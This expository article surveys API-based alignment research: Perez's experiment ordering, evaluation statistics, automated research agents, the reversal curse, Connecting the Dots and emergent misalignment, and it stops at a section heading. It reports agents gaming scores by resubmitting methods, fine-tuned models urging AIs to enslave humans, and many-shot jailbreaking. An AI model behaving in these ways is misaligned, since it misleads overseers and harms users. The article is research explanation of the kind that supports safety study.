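# Alignment research through model APIs, without GPUs of one's own

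## Research through an API and Ethan Perez's order of experiments

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very long list of numbers that hold what it has learned. Some researchers study the model's internals, meaning its weights and its activations (the values it computes while processing a text). This work is called interpretability. Other researchers study behaviour by giving the model questions or tasks and counting how often it lies, flatters the user or helps with something dangerous.

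Anyone with a laptop and a credit card can study a model's behaviour. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge per token for access to their models through an API, which lets a program send text to a model on the company's computers and get text back. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens. This is called black-box access because the researcher sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internals.

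A fine-tuning endpoint also lets outside researchers study how a model changes after it learns something in particular. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen, usually small, dataset. The endpoint is an API service that runs this training on the customer's data and then lets the customer query the resulting model, while the company keeps the weights. Owain Evans's group used this approach to study what models infer from their training data.

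Doing the same on one's own hardware costs far more. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, might have 70 billion weights at two bytes each, which fill 140 gigabytes. A common version of Nvidia's H100, a standard GPU (the type of chip that runs these models), holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone require two. Ordinary training also stores several other numbers for each weight, which brings the total to roughly 16 bytes per weight, or about 1.1 terabytes, and requires fourteen H100s. A technique called LoRA saves a great deal of memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Another option is a hosted training service, which trains an open-weight model on its own GPUs at the customer's instruction. The companies' best models cannot be run on one's own hardware at all, because the companies do not release the weights.

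### The order of attempts

Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who also supervises many outside projects, described his working method in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* in February 2024. His aim, taken from a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, is to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". A message to a chatbot on a phone can answer a question that would otherwise require a long training run, and Perez thinks choosing experiments this carefully yields at least ten times as much information per hour.

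The core of the post is a list of ways to get a model to do something, in the order in which to try them. Perez wants a very strong reason before anyone skips a step. Suppose the job is to have a model write test questions that reveal whether other models flatter their users, for instance by agreeing with a wrong opinion because the user holds it. (Perez has used the list for writing tests with models.)

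The researcher starts in a chat window, without code, and sends 10 to 100 messages to various models. The first questions they generate will probably have a recognisable flaw, such as a user opinion so absurd that no model would go along with it. The researcher describes the flaw in the prompt and tries again. Next, the researcher writes 1 to 10 excellent examples by hand and pastes them into the prompt. If the questions are still poor, the researcher finds a labelled dataset and adds as many of its examples as possible, maybe up to the limit of what the model can read at once.

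The next step is best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N answers to the same prompt and keeping the one that a prompted model or a trained scoring model judges best. Perez calls 8 draws all right and 100 great. If one in ten generated questions is good, eight draws contain at least one good question 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and a hundred draws almost always do. The judge must be able to recognise a good question, and sampling costs N times as much, but this step still requires no training.

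Supervised fine-tuning, or training the model on examples of the desired answers, comes only after these steps. Perez would usually begin with OpenAI's endpoint, because its default settings are good, and turn to open-weight models afterwards if needed. The endpoint is now closed to new users, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. The settings that matter most are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and the number of passes through the data. As a quick check, Perez suggests that the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the right answer, should fall below what guessing would give. For a choice between two answers, that is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. He also looks at accuracy, because the loss on unseen examples sometimes gets worse while accuracy is still improving.

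Reinforcement learning is generally the last resort. The model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This takes longer, uses more computing power and needs more complicated code than the other methods. Trying best-of-N first with the same scorer shows what highly rated answers look like, which can reveal a faulty scorer before any money is spent on training.

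Perez also says that an experiment the researcher runs often should take no more than about 16 hours, so that it can run overnight and the researcher can read the results in the morning and have the next version ready by evening. If it takes longer, he suggests a smaller model, a shorter prompt or fewer test items. He considers 1,000 items pretty safe and would not go below 300. He takes that minimum from experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

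Perez limits the post to highly experimental work on language models and expressly excludes interpretability. He also leaves out the choice of project, which he calls important but a separate matter. In an interview about choosing projects, he said that heavy experimenting suits work that samples from the OpenAI API and matters less in more conceptual areas. One reader of the interview objected that starting from whatever looks quick and easy, and from what other people talk about, leads to mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez guessed in reply that they disagreed about whether alignment lacks ideas or execution. The objection seems partly fair, since answering questions faster doesn't make them better questions.

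Perez puts prompting, examples and best-of-N before any training, and his fine-tuning starts on a company's machines. A researcher without GPUs can therefore get a long way into a project before having to rent one. Perez does not argue that researchers can do without GPUs, and some of his tips are about saving GPU memory.

### What an experiment costs and how much it tells

Suppose a model flatters the user on 20% of test prompts, with one answer per prompt. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. It is 2.3 percentage points with 300 prompts and 1.3 with 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 15% to 25% with 300 prompts and from about 17% to 23% with 1,000.

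That is enough to see that a behaviour exists, but comparing models takes more prompts. If a second model, tested on separate prompts, flatters the user 25% of the time, the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 3.4 points at 300 prompts per model, which is too large to tell the two apart. At 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, which is small enough. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. At a rate of 1%, 300 prompts produce about three cases, and the simple formula gives an interval that extends below zero. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites a finding that intervals of this type are unreliable at a few hundred items or fewer, and Perez's minimum is right at the edge of that range.

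Now let the researcher ask each of 1,000 prompts ten times and get answers of 300 tokens. That makes 3 million output tokens. If the prompts are 200 tokens long, the model also reads 2 million input tokens. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, as they stood in November 2026, the experiment costs:

| Model | Output | Input | Total | Total in batch mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1.50 | $0.20 | $1.70 | $0.85 |
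| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $30 | $4 | $34 | $17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $60 | $8 | $68 | $34 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $120 | $16 | $136 | $68 |

In batch mode, the company charges half the price but may return the answers later. Having Haiku grade all 10,000 answers would add about a dollar. These figures are a lower bound for models that reason at length before answering, because they will write many more than 300 tokens.

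Putting n = 10,000 into the formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which is too small because the ten answers to each prompt are not independent. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts always bring out flattery and the other 800 never do, every later answer to a prompt repeats the first. The researcher has then paid ten times as much and still has data on only 1,000 prompts. Real prompts are less extreme, but answers to the same prompt tend to be similar because they share its topic, its wording and its effect on the model.

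Statisticians express this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ measures how strongly those answers agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of ten answers per prompt at ρ = 0.1, which makes the design effect 1.9. The 10,000 answers are then equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.55 points.

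The value of ρ varies in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five times, and the median ρ was 0.74. At that value, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to only about 1,300 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for a single answer per prompt. On their benchmark, even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%.

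They ran their programming problems at a low temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's answers. Opinions and advice at a higher temperature probably vary more, so repeating each prompt would help more. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking this with a pilot of two or three answers per prompt, then spending the rest of the money on new problems. The exception is a researcher who cares only about these exact 1,000 prompts. Chance in the answers is then the only source of error, and repeating the prompts removes it. But alignment researchers usually want to draw conclusions about prompts in general.

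Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for model evaluations. Standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a free software library that computes them without a GPU. Some alignment work already accounts for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

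### A mistake in the training step

Error bars won't show that a researcher trained the model on the wrong thing. Chat models are fine-tuned on conversations between a user and an assistant, and training makes every token included in the loss more likely. If the loss includes all tokens, the model also learns to write the user's messages, which is rarely what the experiment is about.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, says that including the user's tokens in the training loss is by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research, and that he sees it in almost every project he supervises. The fix is to mask the loss so that only the assistant's tokens count. For example, when training a model to refuse requests for jokes, the loss should include the refusal but not the request. A reader replied that a friend had made this mistake in 2021 with a customer service model. During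 a demonstration for a potential client, the model produced a grossly inappropriate sexual remark that a user had once typed.

The same reader doubted that it is a mistake in general, since training on related side material often helps a model. Marks answered that he had research in mind, and would be mildly surprised if ordinary commercial training often suffered from it. A researcher can't safely conclude that "these answers made the model dishonest" if the model was also learning from the questions. The usual safeguard is a control dataset, which matches the main one except in the feature suspected of causing the effect. It helps only if the loss covers the same parts of the conversation in both.

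### Tools, and then agents

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (January 2025), by John Hughes and Ethan Perez, adds practical advice and distinguishes two ways of working. Hughes, an independent researcher who works with Perez, wrote most of it. In "de-risk mode" the researcher wants a quick answer to an important question and writes throwaway code in a notebook. In "extended project mode", which involves more people and more computing power, researchers review and test the code because one bug can mean repeating weeks of runs. Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He first tried many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, in about 50 lines of code.

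Much of Hughes and Perez's advice applies to API work. They send overnight jobs through the batch interface and save every response, so that a crashed run can resume without paying twice. They warn that an API may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness. Researchers therefore can't count on repeating a run exactly, but they can request a snapshot, a dated and fixed version of the model. Hughes and Perez also published two collections of shared code, one with common tools and one with example projects. They rent GPUs to fine-tune open-weight models, which is further evidence that they never meant to work without GPUs.

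They also tried Devin, an early coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs on its own). It cost $500 a month and got stuck on trivial matters. That was less than two years ago. A commenter on Perez's original post now asks whether the advice still applies at all, arguing that anyone with an agent can run a batch of experiments the same day, and that the hard part is keeping direction and understanding what the results mean. The question challenges the post's main emphasis. In Perez's rough scale for judging collaborators, 70% goes to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45% for speed of implementation alone, and 20% goes to direction.

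The commenter is right about speed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five agents working on ten measurable faults of small open-weight models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the score and went on to the next idea. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat theirs on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

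Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Of the agents' 1,601 methods, 2.4% involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Anyone who lets an agent run experiments through an API should expect this, and the arithmetic above shows roughly how much a rerun can gain from noise.

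In the same study, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This is evidence against the second half of the comment, that direction is the hard part. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found something similar for the design of experiments. A model proposed experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing time, though the interval for that advantage is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times).

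In both studies, however, the problem had already been chosen and a score built for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models no such score. It showed them 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better, using the judgment of experienced researchers as the standard. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that standard 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so 60% is hardly distinguishable from chance. The human standard is shaky as well, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a slightly different weakness. The proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 took up the tasks and methods on which researchers published in 2026, but rarely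 the concrete approaches.

So the 45% for implementation speed looks dated, at least as a way to tell good researchers apart. Agents lack a score to work towards. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) draws the same conclusion from an earlier experiment, in which agents far outperformed two human researchers on a small model, but their best method brought no significant gain on a production model. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck may move from having ideas to evaluating them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry about errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them will notice.

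Perez's order of experiments has held up better than the weights he assigned. An agent can launch a fine-tuning job as easily as it sends a chat message, but the job still takes hours and costs money. A person who reads a hundred messages may find that the test was measuring the wrong thing.

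## Two fine-tuning studies by Owain Evans's group: the reversal curse and Connecting the Dots

Owain Evans directs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, and previously worked on alignment at the University of Oxford. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $1,652,076 for the new group. Many of Evans's co-authors are newcomers. He has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS, a training programme for alignment research, and similar schemes.

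Two studies by Owain Evans's group, from 2023 and 2024, show what a researcher can do with a fine-tuning endpoint. In both, the researchers taught a model something they had made up, then tested what else the model could do with it. Because they wrote the training data, they knew exactly what it contained.

### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do the same. Some of the researchers had found the problem by accident while working on an earlier paper.

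Real people are unsuitable for this test because the model may have seen the same fact in both orders during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of an enormous collection of text. So Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that they paired the names and descriptions at random to avoid overlap with pretraining. If the model correctly names the film's director, it either learned the name from the fine-tuning or got it right by chance.

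The training set described 30 people with the name first, 30 others with the description first, and 30 more in both orders. The last group was there to help, by showing the model that facts come both ways round. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, this made 3,600 short documents. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on them through OpenAI's API and asked about the first two groups in wordings that the model had not seen. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

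| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the exact-match scoring, because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

A model that scored zero could still have learned something, since training might have made the right name more likely without making it the model's top answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, or about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. The right name was the less likely of the two in eleven of twelve such runs across four model sizes, though never by a statistically significant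 margin. Before testing for a difference, they averaged the ten wordings for each person, which left 30 data points per sample rather than 300.

When Berglund and colleagues searched for good settings, they included every token in the training loss, which Sam Marks warns against. This does no harm here because the documents contain no user for the model to imitate. It also rules out lack of practice at writing the names as an explanation for the model's failure to reverse the facts.

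Nothing they tried produced a reversal. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, changed the fine-tuning method and switched to Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. They also trained Llama models on instructions of the form "answer this question with that answer". The models followed more than 80% of these when the question came first, and fewer than 7% when the answer came first. Yet even a small model can make the inference when the fact is in its prompt. Given the fact in one order, every size of GPT-3 could state it in the other order at least 96% of the time.

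Another of their experiments used only prompting. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs. The gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages, because the second question covered only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly.

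Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative, since they could not see GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. To check that, they tested Llama models that had only been pretrained, and all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child.

The API work for each of these two experiments cost about $100. The Llama runs needed a cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs, which belonged to the Center for AI Safety. A Llama model with 30 billion weights typically occupied eight of them for 20 to 160 minutes per pass through the data, so a run of 20 passes took roughly 50 to 430 GPU-hours. The main finding came from the API work, and the Llama runs were a check that the effect was not peculiar to OpenAI's models or its training service.

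### Why models fail to reverse, and whether they still do

An autoregressive model, which includes nearly every well-known chatbot, predicts each token from the tokens before it. When the name comes first in a sentence, training raises

log P(name) + log P(description | name).

The test depends on P(name | description), which isn't in that sum. Bayes' rule relates the two conditional probabilities, so a consistent reasoner who raised one would normally raise the other. But the training doesn't make a model consistent between sentences that give the name and description in opposite orders. Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation in which the training step changes what the model retrieves when it reads the name, but need not change what it retrieves when it reads the description. A 2026 survey, *Beyond the Black Box*, cites a theoretical analysis that also traces the failure to an asymmetry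 in the learned weights.

If that is right, a different kind of training should help, and several studies have found that it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with the names kept intact, and found large gains on reversal. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and raised a billion-weight model from almost no correct reversals to 50%.

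These fixes may be shallower than they look. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internals of models that had learned to reverse facts. The models seemed to store the two directions separately, with little sign of a single fact that they could retrieve in either direction.

So ordinary training still produced the reversal curse in 2026, at least in a small model. We can't infer from this how often current commercial models fail this way. Well-known facts appear in both orders in a large training set, and a model that looks a fact up has it in the prompt, where reversing it is easy. Failures are more likely with rare facts. Golovneva and colleagues say the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things get most of the mentions and most things get very few. Evans has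 since written about a related failure, "negation neglect", in which models fail to learn negations in training.

### Connecting the Dots

The reversal curse is a failure of out-of-context reasoning. A model reasons out of context when it draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training, without having them in the prompt or writing out the steps. In a successful example from Evans (2026), *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. It immediately answers Camilo José Cela, presumably by combining her birth year with the list of winners internally.

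*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder problem, in which no training document states the fact the model has to learn. Evans illustrated this with the function 3x + 1 in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi. (The closest function in the paper is 3x + 2.) Each training document contains a single pair, such as 4 and 13. That pair also fits x + 9 and 4x − 3, so no single document identifies the function. After training on many pairs, the model has to state the function with no examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning first.

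Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks of this kind. The results are for GPT-3.5:

| Task | One training document | Hidden fact | Documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between "City 50337" and another city | City 50337 is Paris | 25,225 | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The definition | 96,000 | Defined most simple functions |
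| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | 6,000 | Weak, but above baseline |
| Mixture of functions | Three pairs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | 6,000 | Poor, but above baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | 32,000 | Gave the right value 80% probability |

In the city task, all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't get the answer from a nearby city. Treutlein and colleagues also added up to 200 km of noise to each distance so that the figures wouldn't match any memorised in pretraining. The trained models could also use what they had inferred. When asked for a common food in the hidden city, with four wrong answers from nearby countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing at random.

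But the 56% applies to famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The prompt also included the fact that each number stood for a real city, a substantial hint.

A model might often answer "Paris" or "x + 14" regardless of its training, so the scores need a baseline. The untrained model makes a poor baseline because it often refuses to answer. Treutlein and colleagues instead asked the trained model about one of the other hidden functions and counted how often it still answered x + 14. With 19 functions, a model that always gives some valid definition will give the right one by chance about 5% of the time. This control requires a few more queries and no further training.

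They also tried putting up to 200 training documents directly into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. They did not optimize the prompts or let the model reason in writing, so the result doesn't show how well prompting can work in general. But it counts against the simple explanation that a fine-tuned model just recalls its training examples when asked and works out the answer from them.

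The coin task shows how much evidence a model can pool. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. To tell which, with a 10% chance of error, takes about

(1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) / 0.1)² ≈ 121 flips,

where 0.458 and 0.4 are the standard deviations of one flip of each coin and 1.28 is the number of standard errors that leaves a 10% tail. The exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122. Asked directly, every model leaned towards 80%, including those trained on the 70% coin. The models trained on 80% leaned further, however, and from the strength of the preference Treutlein and colleagues could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

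The models also learned to exaggerate the coin's bias, putting the chance of heads for the 80% coin at over 90%. Treutlein and colleagues could not find out why. One of their two guesses was an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's training procedure, but they could not check this, which is a common problem when training a model on someone else's machines.

Other failures look haphazard. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned x + 5, which it often defined as x + 2 or x + 3. In a separate run, it defined x + 883 correctly. It struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2, and was barely better than the baseline at applying one hidden function to the output of another.

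The model could, however, invert functions, giving an input that would produce a specified output. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to invert simple arithmetic during pretraining, whereas nothing in pretraining links an invented director to an invented film.

The main experiments took just over 100 fine-tuning runs on OpenAI's service. *Connecting the Dots* gives no total cost, but because of cost, GPT-4 got fewer runs than GPT-3.5 and none on the functions task. OpenAI contributed credits. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. As an independent check, Treutlein and colleagues repeated the parity task on two Llama 3 models, using one A100 GPU for the smaller and four for the larger. Both beat the baseline, although the smaller one was better at stating the hidden values.

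### Deleting dangerous facts

A developer might try to keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen by deleting that information from the training data. Evans compares this to blacking out lines in classified documents. The remaining text, spread across thousands of documents, may contain enough clues to recover what was deleted. In the experiment, City 50337 represents the dangerous fact and the distances represent the remaining clues. Evans worries most about a model that infers the deleted fact during training and can already use it to make plans when training ends.

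He doesn't claim that models can do this. He acknowledged that removing whole documents would leave far fewer clues than blacking out lines, and he called the abilities in the study "not that impressive". Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do it in cases that mattered for safety.

In the interview, Trazzi raised an objection from Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, that the model already knows what 3x + 1 is, so fine-tuning may only attach a new name to an old idea. Evans replied that the models had learned a wide range of functions, some with large constants, and that in one task the functions had no names. He also accepted that something like Byrnes's account could be part of the explanation. Settling the question requires examining the model's internals, which Wang and colleagues did for the city and function tasks in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations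 for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). But Byrnes's point offers limited reassurance about facts deleted from training data, because a model that knows plenty of general chemistry may need only to attach the missing label.

Later work has found more of this behaviour. Evans calls Ryan Greenblatt's recent experiments, in which models chain two or three facts without writing anything down, a notable update on past work. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an odder case from Evans's group: a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, is a similar result.

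These inferences are not always sound. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and found that the same mechanism produces both correct conclusions and invented ones. The models link concepts they learned together, whether or not the concepts are related. A model that infers a deleted fact may therefore get it wrong, which makes the danger smaller but harder to predict.

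### Does a small fine-tuning run resemble pretraining?

Models learn most of what they know in pretraining, from a huge and varied body of text, whereas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned them on a few thousand artificial sentences for ten epochs. A model might well treat facts learned this way differently. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say they tested fine-tuning because of the cost.

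Two other studies offer a good reply to this objection for the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li, working independently at the same time, trained models from scratch and found the same complete failure to reverse. Grosse and colleagues took pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights and estimated which training texts had most influenced a given answer. Texts with the two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts with them reversed. The first study also used artificial data, and the second relied on approximations and on private models. But these weaknesses differ from those of the fine-tuning experiments, and all three methods support the same conclusion.

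The objection is stronger against *Connecting the Dots*. Real clues to a deleted fact would be scattered among many irrelevant documents, with no label like "City 50337" linking them. Treutlein and colleagues concede this, but add that the variety of pretraining data might also help a model generalise. Greenblatt's results do concern facts from pretraining, but in questions like the Taylor Swift one, some document states each fact outright, so they don't show a model inferring a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce this kind of inference, but much weaker evidence that a model will still learn facts deleted from its pretraining data.

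### How Evans works

Perez's advice is largely about getting to the next result sooner. Evans says he also sets aside time away from experiments and reading. He uses that time to think about how language models work, mostly alone with pen and paper or at a whiteboard, and to talk to people outside the project.

Evans studied philosophy and has run experiments on human subjects. He looks for ideas that people discuss without a clear definition or a way to measure them. One was "situational awareness", which he defines as a model's knowledge of what it is and of its surroundings, and the ability to act on that knowledge. His group built about 17 tasks with some 12,000 questions to measure it.

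Before *Connecting the Dots*, Evans asked various alignment researchers whether the experiments would work, and for most of the results they said no. Asking in advance is an easy way to guard against hindsight bias, since almost any result seems obvious once explained. The poll was informal, and he said he would like stronger evidence that the results were surprising.

He also thinks researchers should write to the standard of a publishable paper, even if they never submit it, because readers need to see that the work is systematic and that other explanations were considered. He said that people overrate the need for industrial-scale computing in safety research, and that fine-tuning GPT-4 through the API was convenient and "not that expensive". He called this a great situation for researchers, but said it might change.

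## Emergent misalignment: what API experiments showed and what required model internals

Evans's group taught models invented facts in the reversal curse paper and *Connecting the Dots*. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, in which they taught a model a bad habit instead. They again used OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoint, this time with GPT-4o, one of the stronger models then available.

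*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that built on the result, describes the training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The user seems to be a novice and wants something simple. The assistant supplies the insecure code and doesn't mention the problem.

Betley and colleagues then asked the trained model unrelated questions. Evans (2025) gave some of the answers in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, the model said that AIs should enslave humans. It also expressed admiration for the Nazis and gave dangerous advice without any warning. Before announcing the result, the group asked people in a small survey to predict it. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the respondents had not expected it.

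The main test consists of eight open-ended questions, and another model grades the answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers to each of these questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was aligned, whether it was coherent and whether it contained code. They discarded incoherent answers and usually those with code, since a model trained on 6,000 coding tasks may respond to any question with code. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader, which counted malice and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts but not a wish for more power alone. We therefore can't compare misalignment rates across these papers directly.

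GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only some of the time and otherwise behaved normally. GPT-4.1 gave them substantially more often. The misaligned models also did worse than the original model on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, scoring 47.4%. TruthfulQA, an older test from Evans's group, measures how often models repeat common falsehoods.

### The control datasets

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with models trained on three other datasets:

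| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant gives | Misaligned on the eight questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with an undisclosed hole | Yes |
| Secure | The same | Correct code | Almost never |
| Educational | Code with a hole, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | The same code as in the insecure set | Almost never |
| Jailbreak | Help with something harmful | The help | Almost never |

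The secure set shows that neither the coding requests nor fine-tuning as such causes the effect. The educational set has the same answers as the insecure set, so if the loss covers only the assistant's tokens, the model learns to produce the same text in both cases. The sets differ in whether the user wanted the security hole. The jailbreak set tests whether training on insecure code had simply stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. It had not, since the insecure-code model still refused most of them.

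A little arithmetic shows why the user's request could matter so much. Suppose the model starts out giving a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant slips a hole into the code half the time, and a decent one does so by accident once in a thousand times. After one bad answer, the probability of malice is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If the user asked for the security hole, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability of malice would stay at 1%. The numbers are invented and fine-tuning isn't literally Bayesian updating, but this is close to the explanation Evans gives. Each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious because malice makes the bad code more likely, and nothing in the data rewards staying decent on other subjects.

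Training on the educational control data produced more misalignment than first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this data, then asked the eight questions in a prompt that resembled it, with a teacher preparing materials for a class. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. So a legitimate purpose greatly reduces misalignment, but in at least one model, some remains that appears only on prompts like those in training.

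### Weaker models and repeated runs

Betley and colleagues ran the same experiment on weaker models, including the open-weight families Qwen and Llama, and found much less misalignment. Evans's best guess is that a model becomes broadly misaligned only if it understands why the behaviour is bad, which means recognising that the code is insecure, that the user didn't ask for this, and that it might harm them. He doesn't think this explains all the variation. Other datasets do make small models broadly misaligned, so the weaker effect seems to be partly due to the insecure-code data.

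The same training can also give different results from one run to the next. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1, differing only in random seed, on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. They added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) intended to limit the damage. The researchers later told the models to be funny when roleplaying and asked their names. Some never answered "Hitler", while others did so up to 90% of the time.

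Suppose an effect appears in 30% of training runs. A researcher who trains one model has a 70% chance of missing it, however many questions they ask that model. With three models the chance falls to 34% (0.7³), and with ten to 3%. Dubiński and colleagues generally trained three to ten models per condition, each of which is a separate training job to pay for.

### What OpenAI found inside GPT-4o

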